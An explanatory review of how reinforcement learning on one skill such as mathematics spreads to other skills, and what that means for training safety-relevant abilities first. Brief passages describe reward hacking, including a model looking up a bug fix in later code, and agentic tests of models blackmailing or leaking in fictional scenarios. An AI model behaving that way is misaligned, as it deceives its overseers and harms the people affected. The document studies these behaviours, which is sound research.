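# How reinforcement learning on one skill spreads to others, and what that means for training safety-relevant skills first

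## Targeted reinforcement learning and the aim of a differential effect

Targeted reinforcement learning makes a language model better at one chosen skill. A developer gives the model tasks that require the skill, scores its attempts, and adjusts it to make attempts like the better ones more likely. It began mainly with mathematics and code, because a program can check the answers. Some AI risk researchers want to use it to improve skills that would help people handle those risks, such as forecasting or finding errors in an argument, before the most dangerous capabilities arrive. The plan depends on how much training on one skill improves others. Improving only a model's forecasting would be a fairly clear gain for safety, but if the same training also made the model better at building more powerful AI, the gain might shrink or even become a loss.

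### One step of reinforcement learning

Developers build a language model in two phases. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training then teaches it to follow instructions and solve problems, usually with a mix of two methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers written by people or other models. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own attempts and gets a score for each. To see what a round of training did, researchers compare the trained model with its base model, which is the model as it was before that round. A base model in this sense may already have gone through some post-training.

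A common algorithm for reinforcement learning on language models is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The Chinese developer DeepSeek introduced it in *DeepSeekMath* (2024) and used it on a larger scale in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). In each training step for R1 the model faced 32 questions and wrote 16 attempts at each, 512 in all. GRPO compares every attempt with the other attempts at the same question. If there are *G* attempts with scores $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the "advantage" of attempt *i* is

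$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose the model makes eight attempts at a problem and gets two right, with a score of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 2/8 = 0.25. The variance is (2 × 0.75² + 6 × 0.25²)/8 = 0.1875, and its square root, the standard deviation, is 0.433. Each correct attempt therefore gets (1 − 0.25)/0.433 = +1.73 and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 = −0.58. (This divides by the group size, the convention that *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) writes out. Dividing by seven instead of eight gives +1.62 and −0.54. *OR Else* (2026) points out that the estimate depends on this choice, though the choice never changes which attempts come out ahead.)

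The update makes tokens more likely in attempts with a positive advantage and less likely in attempts with a negative one. To keep the update from going too far, training caps how much a single update can improve the objective by changing an attempt's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy.

A rare success counts for more than a common one. If one attempt out of eight is correct, that attempt gets a score of +2.65. If none or all eight are correct, every score equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the question. This kind of reinforcement learning therefore needs some skill to start from. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at startups and AI labs for the research group Epoch AI, and several wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3% of the time, or once in 64 or 128 tries.

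In the simplest form of GRPO, every token in an attempt gets the same advantage. If the model makes a false start, notices it, tries another route and reaches the right answer, the whole sequence gets credit, including the step where it noticed the mistake. This is one reason to expect training to have effects beyond the subject of the questions. DeepSeek trained a first version, R1-Zero, from a pretrained model with no SFT, rewarding only correct answers and a required format. Its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also became longer and began to include checks and second thoughts that nobody had specifically asked for.

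### Where the score comes from

For R1-Zero, the scores came from a verifier, a program that checks whether an answer is correct. In mathematics, the model had to put its final answer in a fixed place, such as a box, and a rule compared it with the known answer. For code, a compiler ran the attempt against test cases. *Tulu 3* (2024) gave this approach its usual name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR).

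Many useful tasks have no reference answer. For these, developers train a reward model, a second model that learns from preferences between answers and then scores whole answers. The preferences traditionally come from people, but they can also come from another model. To build its reward model for helpfulness, DeepSeek used one of its earlier models to compare each pair of answers four times, and kept 66,000 pairs for which the preference was clear enough.

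A reward model is easier to fool than a good verifier. Under heavy training, a model may learn to get high scores by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task as intended, which is called reward hacking. For this reason, DeepSeek did not use reward models for its reasoning tasks. In R1's final stage of reinforcement learning, it used preference-based rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. Verifiers can be fooled too. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to reward hacking as the most important quality of a training environment, and one gave the example of a model looking up the fix for a software bug in later versions of the code.

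A training environment is a set of tasks with a way of scoring attempts at them. It can be as simple as a list of mathematics problems with answers, or as complex as a working imitation of a spreadsheet program in which the model has to build a table. According to Barber and Denain's sources, most tasks cost $200 to $2,000 each. Barber and Denain also cite a press report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on environments in a year. Anyone who wants to add a skill to this market has to supply tasks and a grader that a lab can use. Where good examples are easy to write but reliable grading is hard, SFT may be more practical, since it can use a single good example and doesn't need a range of better and worse attempts.

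### Transfer

Transfer is a change in a model's skill at tasks it was not trained on. It is positive if the model gets better at them, zero if nothing changes, and negative if it gets worse. Researchers call tasks in-domain if they are of the same kind as the training tasks, and out-of-domain otherwise. Researchers decide where to draw that line, and their choice can make a result look broader than it is.

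*DeepSeekMath* shows how much a finding of transfer can depend on where the line between in-domain and out-of-domain is drawn. Its reinforcement learning used about 144,000 questions related to two English mathematics collections, GSM8K and MATH. Scores on those rose by 5.3 and 4.9 percentage points. On two Chinese mathematics benchmarks, which the paper counts as out-of-domain, they rose by 6.4 and 4.2 points. By the paper's definition this is positive transfer, about as large as the in-domain gain. But the transfer is from mathematics in English to mathematics in Chinese, so it is little evidence that the model improved in other subjects, such as history.

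On tasks less similar to the training task, the reported effects are often close to zero. *Tulu 3* reports gains on the targeted benchmarks and steady performance elsewhere. *Design the Feedback, Not Just the Reward* (2026) trained a model for a particular application and then tested it in five other areas, including code editing, long documents and competition mathematics. Scores stayed level or rose modestly. The paper describes this as consistent with transferable skills, which is fair for the scores that rose, but the level scores are equally consistent with no transfer.

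Negative transfer is easiest to see in pretraining. DeepSeek trained a small model on 400 billion tokens of code and then on 150 billion tokens of mathematics. During the second stage, its score fell from 25.0% to 12.2% on one coding benchmark and from 40.0% to 17.0% on another, while its score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, rose from 25.0% to 36.2%. So it makes little sense to ask whether training "transfers" without saying to what. Mixing the code and mathematics in one stage avoided nearly all of the loss in coding. The experiment used next-token training, so the effect may not be the same size in reinforcement learning.

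R1-Zero's performance was also uneven. After training on mathematics, code and logic, it did well on graduate-level questions in biology, physics and chemistry. But DeepSeek found it limited at writing and at open-domain question answering, where questions can come from any subject, and added further training stages to compensate.

### Changing the order in which capabilities arrive

Transfer matters here because of an older idea, differential technological development, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed in 2002. The strategy is to reduce risk by influencing the order in which technologies appear, slowing harmful ones where possible and speeding up those that protect against them. For example, a society is safer if the ability to make vaccines within weeks arrives before the ability to engineer new pathogens than if it arrives after, even if the society ends up with both. The strategy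 is attractive when nobody can stop the dangerous technology outright, because people can speed up a defence without the consent from others that a ban generally requires.

*International AI projects should promote differential AI development*, from the research organisation Forethought, applies the idea to the capabilities of AI systems. Forethought is most worried about the ability to do AI research and development, because automating this work could make all other progress much faster. The essay contrasts this ability with helpful capabilities that it calls "artificial wisdom": forecasting, policy analysis, ethical deliberation, finding agreements that benefit both sides, and rapid education. Ideally, AI would become superhuman at these first, much as it became superhuman at chess and Go long before it could do most other things.

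In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) propose work that people could start now to speed up protective AI capabilities. They expect market forces to produce most valuable applications soon after these become possible, so outside effort may speed some up by only weeks or months. But when AI is advancing quickly, capabilities can change a lot in a few months, and a small speedup might be enough for a protective capability to arrive before the danger it addresses. They recommend collecting data for the chosen skills, such as sets of identified errors, and building robust ways to grade performance, since a good grader allows rapid automated learning. BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, similarly argues for benchmarks of beneficial capabilities such as safety research and cyber defence, on the grounds that developers now test mostly for general and dangerous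 ones.

The most specific version of the proposal is in Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, by Greenblatt and Stastny. They want AI to become able to automate safety work earlier relative to more dangerous milestones. They suggest training models to make accurate and calibrated forecasts, where calibrated means that events given an 80% probability happen about 80% of the time. They also want better strategic judgment and philosophical skill, and they mention reinforcement learning in environments built from safety research.

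Some of these skills suit reinforcement learning better than others. Forecasts can be checked against what happens, although this may take months. Error-finding can be tested by asking for mistakes whose location is already known. Conceptual reasoning is harder to check. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, describes conceptual research as work that experiments and formal methods cannot easily evaluate, and argues that making AI safe may require a lot of it. Ordinary training may also neglect this work. *The best model for philosophy and conceptual research* cites the researcher Wei Dai's argument that AI capabilities lean heavily towards short tasks with checkable answers. One approach would be to build a reward model for arguments. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* took a step towards this by fine-tuning a model to evaluate critiques, but most of the improvement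 was in spotting poor critiques, so it is unclear how well such a judge could rank good ones.

### Three possible outcomes

However, dangerous work may need the same skills as safety work. For example, a safety researcher has to reason without a known answer when judging whether an argument that a system is safe is sound. A researcher trying to make AI more powerful has to do the same when choosing which ideas deserve an expensive experiment. Training that improves the first kind of judgment could well improve the second, and the model's developer can use it for either.

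This is probably more serious for some skills than for others. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) treats automated negotiation as peripheral to AI progress, but allows that automating research in one field may help automate it in others. Greenblatt and Stastny want to avoid bringing dangerous milestones forward, but concede that some general acceleration might be unavoidable. Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt call gains on tasks other than the intended one "spillover". They would prefer grading methods that produce little of it, but they don't think some spillover rules out a relative benefit.

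Whether they are right depends on how much the g, ain spreads, which can be measured by a spillover ratio: the gain in an unintended capability divided by the gain in the targeted skill. In a hypothetical case, training raises a model's forecasting score by 10 points, and the capability to worry about is AI research. If the research score rises by half a point, the ratio is 0.05 and the gain has stayed narrow. If it rises by 4 points, forecasting may still have moved ahead relative to research, but the gain has spread and more capable AI research arrives sooner. If it rises by 10 points or more, the relative gain is gone and the training has mostly sped everything up.

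The boundary between the last two cases does not have to be at a ratio of one, because points on a forecasting benchmark and points on a research benchmark are different units. A small improvement in AI research might speed up dangerous capabilities more than a large improvement in forecasting speeds up protection. Training with a ratio of 0.4 could still do more harm than good if those 4 points of research improvement let a lab automate its experiments.

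## Comparisons across released models

Estimating how far a gain spreads takes the least compute when researchers test models that others have already trained. Many developers publish a trained model whose base model is also public, so a researcher can run both on the same benchmarks and subtract one score from the other. This covers far more training recipes than one team could try. But the difference in scores also reflects everything else that changed between the two models, and the published averages depend heavily on a few unusual cases.

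### Eighteen models and their base models

For *Breaking Barriers*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) searched Hugging Face, a site where developers publish open-weight models (models that anyone can download). In April 2025 they collected 466 text models that had at least 10 likes and a description mentioning reasoning or chain of thought. They used a language model to pick out the ones that had probably gone through reinforcement learning, then checked those manually, which left 31. Of these, 12 had public training data, between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and a base model that could already follow basic instructions. They then added one small model as a special case and larger versions of the models already chosen, for a total of 18.

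They tested every model and its base on 16 benchmarks: four in mathematics, seven in coding and five in what they call knowledge-intensive reasoning (medicine, law, finance and checking claims against tables). Whether a benchmark counted as in-domain depended on what the model had trained on.

Their main measure is a weighted accuracy gain. If benchmark *t* has $N_t$ problems, each run $R_t$ times, and the trained model and its base have accuracies $A_t$ and $B_t$, then

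$$\Delta = \frac{\sum_t N_t R_t (A_t - B_t)}{\sum_t N_t R_t}$$

DeepScaleR, for example, a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, gained 7.6 points on GSM8K (1,319 school problems), 5.0 on MATH-500 (500 problems), 5.2 on a 30-problem competition and 1.4 on a 40-problem competition, with each competition run 16 times. Weighting each gain by the number of answers (1,319, 500, 480 and 640) gives an average gain of 5.4 points. GSM8K, the easiest of the four, has almost half the weight.

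The second measure is an odds ratio:

$$\hat\theta = \frac{\sum_t N_t R_t A_t (1 - B_t)}{\sum_t N_t R_t B_t (1 - A_t)}$$

The odds of a correct answer are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong. If the score on a single benchmark rises from 50% to 60%, the odds rise from 1 to 1.5, a ratio of 1.5. A rise from 90% to 95% is half as many points, but it raises the odds from 9 to 19, a ratio of 2.1. A ratio above 1 means the trained model did better.

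Averaged over the 18 models, accuracy rose by 2.87 points in-domain and fell by 3.19 points out-of-domain. Models trained on mathematics, code or both gained 11.08 points on mathematics and 5.82 on code, and lost 0.27 on the knowledge-intensive tasks. Training on either mathematics or code also seemed to improve performance on the other. Models trained only on mathematics, for example, gained 2.18 points on mathematics and 4.77 on code. Hu and colleagues conclude that gains carry over between tasks with similar, structured reasoning, but mostly not to other tasks.

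### How much of this is answer format

The in-domain average depends on two versions of Absolute Zero Reasoner, both trained on code, which gained 30.12 and 25.01 points in-domain. Without them, the in-domain average is about −0.2 and the out-of-domain average is about −3.7.

Their base models' scores look implausibly low. The 7-billion-parameter base scored 0.5% on MBPP, a set of simple Python exercises, and 11.4% on GSM8K, compared with 76.8% and 80.1% after training. A 7-billion-parameter model built for coding can surely write short Python programs, so most of its answers were probably in a form that the scorer couldn't read. The 14-billion-parameter base got 4.3% on TabFact, which asks whether a table supports a claim, so guessing should get about half right. The study included both models as larger versions of the special case, which had not gone through the filter for base models that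 follow instructions.

The same problem affects the apparently strong transfer in code-trained models, which gained 9.49 points on code and 15.44 on mathematics. The 9.49 is the mean of three models' changes (+4.61, −6.27 and +30.12), and the last is the model whose GSM8K score rose from 11.4% to 80.1%.

Trained models can fail on format too. Skywork-o1, trained on code and mathematics, gained 6.96 points in-domain and lost 26.41 out-of-domain. Its TabFact score fell from 64.2% to 7.1%. A model that could no longer read tables would still be right about half the time by guessing between TabFact's two possible answers. Much of this "negative transfer" therefore probably comes from the model no longer answering in the expected format. That matters to users who need the format, but it is little evidence about the model's reasoning.

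Medians are less sensitive to such cases. The median change was a gain of 1.7 points in-domain and a loss of 2.5 out-of-domain, and 13 of the 18 models did better in-domain than out-of-domain. The direction of the finding therefore holds, though the sizes of the effects are doubtful.

Five of the 18 models allow a cleaner comparison. They share one base, a 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, and this base answers in a readable form (74.7% on GSM8K, 66.8% on TabFact).

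| Model | Trained on | In-domain gain | Out-of-domain gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR | Mathematics | +5.40 | +1.67 |
| DeepCoder | Code | +4.61 | +4.01 |
| STILL-3 | Mathematics | +4.31 | −1.33 |
| ZR1 | Code and mathematics | +2.82 | −5.47 |
| Open-RS3 | Mathematics | −0.59 | −0.34 |

The five models' scores change by an average of +3.3 in-domain and −0.3 out-of-domain. If all out-of-domain skills count as the unintended capability, the spillover ratio is 0.87 for DeepCoder, 0.31 for DeepScaleR and about −1.9 for ZR1. These three models have the same starting point, so the differences between their ratios must come from the data, the training recipe or noise, and a before-and-after comparison cannot show which.

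In other cases it isn't clear which training step produced the gain. Hu and colleagues list one of Nvidia's Nemotron models as trained by reinforcement learning on instruction following. It scored 56.2% on a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with 2.9% for the Llama model it started from. It is hard to attribute that gain to practice at following instructions, because the comparison includes every stage of training between the two models, including any SFT on mathematics.

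Hu and colleagues also report that models trained on knowledge-intensive data gained 21.40 points on mathematics, and suggest that messier reasoning includes the structured kind. The two finance models in their set don't fit this pattern. One improved on none of the four mathematics benchmarks, and the other fell from 67.5% to 22.1% on the 2024 competition.

*Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from other released models, including DeepSeek's distilled models and Qwen's QwQ-32B. It reports large gains, particularly in mathematics and logic, and little forgetting except in culture and knowledge. It attributes much of the gain to better instruction following. One exception, the specialized mathematics model Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, forgot a good deal across many categories.

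### The Transferability Index

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, audited more than 20 open-weight reasoning models, some trained by reinforcement learning and some by SFT. They sorted 12 benchmarks into three groups of four: mathematics, other reasoning (code, graduate-level science, planning and medical exam questions) and non-reasoning (conversation, following instructions, spotting made-up content and common sense about time). Within a group they took each benchmark's gain as a fraction of the base model's score, and averaged these fractions. If $A_t$ and $B_t$ are again the scores of the trained model and its base on benchmark *t*, the relative gain for a group of *n* benchmarks is

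$$\bar{g} = \frac{1}{n} \sum_t \left( \frac{A_t}{B_t} - 1 \right)$$

The Transferability Index is the relative gain in one of the other two groups divided by the relative gain in mathematics, times 100. It is a kind of spillover ratio, with mathematics as the targeted skill.

DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's scores on the four mathematics benchmarks rose from 8.9 to 57.3 (a relative gain of 5.44), from 6.8 to 40 (4.88), from 62.1 to 87 (0.40) and from 21.6 to 37.2 (0.72). The mean relative gain was 2.86. On other reasoning, the relative gains were 0.78 in science, 2.76 in code, 0.32 in planning and −0.04 in medicine, with a mean of 0.96. The index for other reasoning is therefore 0.96/2.86 × 100, or about 33. For non-reasoning tasks it is −3.1.

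By this index, all nine SFT models listed in the audit had negative transfer to non-reasoning tasks, while five of the six models trained by reinforcement learning had positive transfer. Huan and colleagues conclude that the training method predicts transfer better than model size or family does. However, the index can be badly misleading because it divides by base scores and then by the gain in mathematics. The table compares the index with the plain change in points, averaged over the four non-reasoning benchmarks.

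| Model | Method | Average change in points | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B-SimpleRL | Reinforcement learning | −0.1 | +104.5 |
| Llama3.1-8B-SimpleRL | Reinforcement learning | 0.0 | +76.1 |
| LIMO-32B | SFT | −3.3 | −6.7 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | Reinforcement learning | −14.4 | −6.8 |
| S1.1-32B | SFT | −17.0 | −36.8 |

The model with the highest non-reasoning index in the audit didn't improve on average. Its score on CoQA, a conversational question-answering benchmark, rose from 0.3% to 1.3%. That one-point increase counts as a relative gain of 333% and outweighs losses elsewhere. The Llama model's index comes mainly from a rise from 0.2% to 0.7% on the same benchmark.

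A large gain in mathematics has the opposite effect and makes real losses look small. DAPO-Qwen-32B lost 24 points on following instructions and almost 27 on spotting made-up content. Its index is nonetheless almost the same as that of LIMO-32B, which lost about three points on average, because DAPO's relative gain in mathematics was more than three times as large. (The published scores give −8.3 for DAPO rather than −6.8, which doesn't change the point.)

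A small gain in mathematics inflates the index. The most extreme value in the paper, +741.5 for other reasoning, comes from a model that Huan and colleagues trained themselves with SFT. Its relative gain in mathematics was only 0.18. Its score on a planning benchmark rose from 10.7 to 69.3, but it got worse at code and medicine.

The models in the two groups also had different starting points. All six reinforcement-learning models began as plain pretrained models, while seven of the nine SFT models began as models that had already learned to follow instructions and so had much more of that ability to lose. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, scores 47.4 on the instruction-following benchmark before instruction tuning and 80.0 after it. SFT may still do more damage than reinforcement learning, but the team's own training experiments are better evidence on that because they start both methods from the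 same base model. The 2026 version of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* instead credits training on a model's own attempts, whether by reinforcement learning or another method.

Answer format matters here as well. Qwen3-14B can reason at length before answering or answer directly. On HaluEval, the benchmark for spotting made-up content, it scores 70.7 with reasoning off and 5.5 with reasoning on. The weights are the same in both modes, so lost knowledge can't explain the drop. A reasoning model can apparently fail these tests just by answering in the style it learned for mathematics.

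The individual scores are more informative than the index. Coding scores rose in 13 of the 15 models that have an index, though some of the gains may come from coding data used in training, since DeepSeek's distilled model also learned from R1's answers to coding questions. Scores on the medical exam questions fell in 10 of the 15. The only two models that gained much more than a point on them were versions of General-Reasoner, whose training data covers many subjects. These results fit what Hu and colleagues found with different benchmarks and mostly different models, which is that training on mathematics and code often helps with code but rarely with questions that depend on knowing a field.

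### Safety benchmarks and general capability

Other comparisons leave out base models and rank many released models by general capability, then check whether their safety scores follow the same order. Ren, Basart and colleagues did this in *Safetywashing* (2024) because they suspected that much apparent progress in safety was actually progress in general capability.

To measure general capability with a single number, they first tested 24 base models and 22 chat models on 14 capability benchmarks, covering areas such as mathematics, general knowledge and common sense. They put the scores in a matrix *A*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled each column to have mean 0 and variance 1. They then computed how strongly each pair of benchmarks agreed in ranking the models, and took the eigenvector *v* of this correlation matrix with the largest eigenvalue. The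 vector *v* gives the most weight to the benchmarks that agree most with the rest, and *Av* gives each model's capability score.

The score accounts for a share *λ/m* of the variation in rankings across *m* benchmarks, which was 72% for base models and 71% for chat models. If all 14 benchmarks agreed equally with one another, 72% would mean a correlation of about 0.7 between any two. So a model that did well on one usually did well on the others. The score also had a correlation of 0.96 with the logarithm of training compute.

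Ren and colleagues then correlated this score with safety benchmarks, signed so that a positive number means that more capable models look safer. For chat models they found:

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common false beliefs | 0.83 |
| ETHICS | Moral judgment | 0.80 |
| MACHIAVELLI (power) | Not seeking power in text games | 0.46 |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Not filling gaps with stereotypes | 0.29 |
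| CrowS-Pairs | Not preferring stereotyped sentences | 0.18 |
| HarmBench, direct requests | Refusing harmful requests | −0.37 to 0.24 |
| Sycophancy | Not telling users what they want to hear | −0.73 |
| WMDP | Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | −0.87 to −0.86 |

The benchmarks at the top are close to ordinary exams, where general capability helps. On BBQ, the correlation depended heavily on the form of the question. Among base models, accuracy correlated with capability at 0.9 when the text gave enough information to answer, but at only 0.25 when it didn't and the right response was to say so. The WMDP result follows almost directly from the scoring, since that benchmark counts knowledge as unsafe.

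The study recommended putting research effort into problems that scaling alone will not solve. The same logic applies to training safety-relevant skills first. If a skill closely tracks general capability, it will improve anyway as models get better, and targeted training can at most make it improve sooner. A higher score in a new model is then a sign of a differential effect only if the model beats others of the same general capability.

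But these correlations can't show that training on a safety benchmark would raise general capability. Among schoolchildren, shoe size correlates with reading ability because both increase with age. Similarly, the models that Ren and colleagues compared differ enormously in training compute, which raises both ethics and mathematics scores. Reinforcement learning on one skill, unlike added compute, may change one score without affecting the other.

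In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and kept the 48 that gave usable rankings. Across models, scores on reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were so closely related that the two could hardly count as separate abilities. Yet in the before-and-after comparisons, training on mathematics and code often raised reasoning scores without raising knowledge scores. Evidently, even when two abilities rise together as models get larger, a developer can train one without improving the other.

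On safety, Desai and colleagues largely confirmed the 2024 result. Benchmarks of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability than with one another, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behavior. Refusal was an exception. Models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones, so they seem to differ in caution. The study also found that a shared scoring format was a better predictor of agreement between benchmarks than a shared concept, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138 in a regression that included both. Some of the agreement that appears to reflect a common ability may therefore come from similar scoring.

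*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studied models acting as agents, which carry out tasks with tools. Capability, measured by two tests of knowledge, correlated at +0.60 with success on customer-service tasks and at −0.44 with avoiding blackmail and leaks in fictional scenarios. The second correlation suggests that smarter models behave worse, but it shrank to −0.16 when the team went from 21 models to 40, and the uncertainty range includes both values. The team had already been misled once by a small sample, when two safety benchmarks that seemed to trade off against each other across seven models, at −0.64, showed no relation across 18.

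The R-Judge benchmark is closer than the others to the skills that people want to train first. Models read records of what an agent did and judge whether the conduct was unsafe, a task much like finding errors. Their accuracy, with safe and unsafe records weighted equally, correlated at +0.71 with general knowledge. The correlation was only +0.16 for correctly identifying safe records, so it comes mostly from catching unsafe ones. This suggests that noticing danger is a skill that improves as models do. Avoiding harmful conduct varied a good deal between developers whose models had similar knowledge scores, so it looks more like a disposition. Among models from the same developer, the correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail and leaks was sometimes positive and sometimes negative, and averaged −0.14.

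## Experiments that train on one checkable domain

To isolate the effect of one kind of training, several teams have taken a single model, trained it on one kind of checkable task, and tested it on other kinds. Their results appear to conflict. In one experiment, training on mathematics slightly lowers the average score in other subjects. In another, it raises science scores by 15 points. In a third, a model trained on games barely improves at games but gains 22 points in algebra.

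### Starting from a model that already reasons

After auditing released models, Hu and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind. They started from the 1.5-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek had trained to imitate R1, which was also the base of five of the audited models, and trained three copies of it with GRPO. One copy trained on 40,000 mathematics problems, one on 40,000 code problems, and one on 40,000 problems from knowledge-intensive subjects. They used a language model to filter mathematics, code and questions that only test recall out of the third set. Each copy went through its problems once, with the same settings. In a manual check of a sample, 94 to 99% of the automatic scores were correct.

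The copy trained on mathematics gained 3.13 points in-domain and lost 1.81 out-of-domain, a spillover ratio of −0.58. The table gives the change in percentage points on eight of the 16 benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Score before | After mathematics | After code | After knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 74.7 | +4.2 | −4.7 | +1.0 |
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 27.9 | +4.0 | +1.7 | +4.4 |
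| MBPP (simple programs) | 47.4 | +4.0 | +6.6 | +1.9 |
| HumanEval (short functions) | 65.2 | +3.7 | −12.2 | −6.1 |
| BigCodeBench (programs that use libraries) | 11.2 | −0.3 | +14.1 | −1.2 |
| PubMedQA (medical research) | 61.6 | +2.0 | +4.6 | +2.0 |
| MedQA (medical exams) | 26.1 | −2.8 | −3.9 | −4.0 |
| FinBench (finance) | 52.0 | −7.3 | −4.8 | −10.6 |

Mathematics training lowered the weighted out-of-domain average by 1.8 points, but scores rose on 8 of the 12 benchmarks, including six of the seven in coding. Most of the loss probably comes from FinBench alone. Large benchmarks count for most of the weighted average, and if each benchmark counts equally, the loss becomes a gain of about 0.5 points.

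FinBench and MedQA scores also fell after training on code and after training on knowledge questions. Because scores fell in all three runs, the cause is unlikely to be specific to mathematics training. It is more likely to be something the runs had in common, such as a change in how the model lays out its answers.

Training on mathematics helped with code, but training on code lowered the weighted average in mathematics by about two points. Within coding, the copy trained on code more than doubled its score on BigCodeBench but lost 12 points on HumanEval, even though both benchmarks ask for Python programs.

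The knowledge copy had the strangest results of the three. Its average reward rose by 71% during training, so it clearly learned something about its training problems, but it got worse on four of the five knowledge-intensive benchmarks, which the study counts as in-domain for this copy. It improved in mathematics by about 1.4 points on the weighted average. Hu and colleagues interpret this as one-way transfer from knowledge questions to mathematics, as they did in their audit.

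That reading relies heavily on a small number. Hu and colleagues repeated the mathematics run, apparently with the same settings, to see what happens over a longer period. After one pass through the data, the second run was at +4.53 in-domain and −0.92 out-of-domain, compared with +3.13 and −1.81 for the first. Two runs of the same training can therefore differ by as much as the whole gain from knowledge to mathematics.

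In the longer run, the gap between in-domain and out-of-domain results widened quickly during the first pass through the data and slowly after it. After 100 steps, the model had gained 1.74 points in-domain and lost 0.31 out-of-domain. After 600 steps, or about one pass, it had gained 4.53 and lost 0.92, and after 1,200 steps it had gained 4.72 and lost 1.47. Hu and colleagues attribute the widening gap to overfitting, meaning that the model adapts to the particular problems it sees.

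The size of the in-domain gain is uncertain because the second run's score on MATH-500 fell while its scores on the other three mathematics benchmarks rose. It got about 73% on MATH-500 at all four checkpoints with published scores, down from 84.2% before training. The first run had reached 87.1%. A change in how the answers were scored would explain the drop better than a sudden loss of skill on one test.

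Hu and colleagues also varied the algorithm and the starting model. With DAPO, a later variant of GRPO, mathematics training changed scores by +3.96 points in-domain and −1.27 out-of-domain. Starting from Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the changes were +6.47 and +1.41. They stress that the gap between the in-domain and out-of-domain changes is about five points in every case. For spillover, the sign of the out-of-domain change matters more than the gap, and that sign changed with the starting model.

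The Llama average also masks large differences between tests. After the model was trained only on mathematics, its score on the MedQA medical exam rose from 20.1% to 53.5%, but its score on simple Python programs fell from 56.1% to 39.5%. Mathematics problems contain hardly any medicine, so the model must already have known many of the MedQA answers. Training changed whether it reached them and put them in a form the scorer could read.

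### Starting from a raw model

Huan and colleagues also trained on mathematics alone, using 47,000 problems, but they started from Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model straight from pretraining. They trained one copy with GRPO for 140 steps, with 16 attempts at each problem. They trained two other copies with SFT on solutions to the same problems written by a larger model, Qwen3-32B, keeping only those with the right answer. One SFT copy learned from the larger model's long reasoning and the other from its more direct answers. The table compares the reinforcement-learning copy with the SFT copy trained on long reasoning.

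| Benchmark | Before | Reinforcement learning | SFT on long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 55.7 | 52.0 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 60.4 | 87.8 | 85.0 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 57.7 | 55.9 |
| LiveCodeBench (code) | 29.7 | 40.6 | 21.9 |
| HeadQA (medical exams) | 37.6 | 40.2 | 34.8 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 65.4 | 68.6 |
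| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 70.0 | 42.3 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 74.0 | 38.2 |
| CoQA (conversation) | 10.0 | 28.2 | 1.7 |
| HaluEval (spotting made-up content) | 35.7 | 40.7 | 2.3 |

Reinforcement learning on mathematics raised every score in the table, by between less than one point and 55 points. But some scores before training were too low to be a good measure of skill. On ACPBench, which is a multiple-choice test here, the score before training was 10.7%, well below what guessing would normally earn. After training, all three copies scored between 65 and 70%, regardless of the training method. They had probably learned to give an answer that the scorer could read.

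The paper's summary overstates how much the gains from reinforcement learning spread to other reasoning tasks. It reports that reinforcement learning averages 60.0 across science, code, planning and medical exams, but the four scores average 51.0. SFT on long reasoning averages 45.3, so the advantage of reinforcement learning is about 6 points, not 15.

The difference between the methods is larger when planning is excluded. Across science, code and medical exams, reinforcement learning gained 9.5 points on average and SFT gained 0.9. Reinforcement learning gained an average of 26.2 points on the four mathematics benchmarks, so its spillover ratio was 0.58 for science, 0.42 for code and 0.10 for medical exams. The starting scores in these three domains are plausible, so the gains there are better evidence of real spillover than the jump in planning.

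SFT clearly damaged the model's performance outside reasoning. Its score for following instructions fell by 27 points, and its score for spotting made-up content fell from 35.7% to 2.3%, which is far below chance if the test asks whether a text is factual. One published example, which shows how this can happen, asked for the request to be repeated word for word, followed by a resignation email. The model trained with reinforcement learning did this. The SFT model reasoned repetitively about the instructions for thousands of tokens and never settled on an answer.

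The comparison uses the same starting model and problems, but it varies more than the training method. The SFT copies learned from another model's writing, and their learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the model, was 50 times higher. SFT with a lower learning rate, or on the model's own correct answers, might have done less harm.

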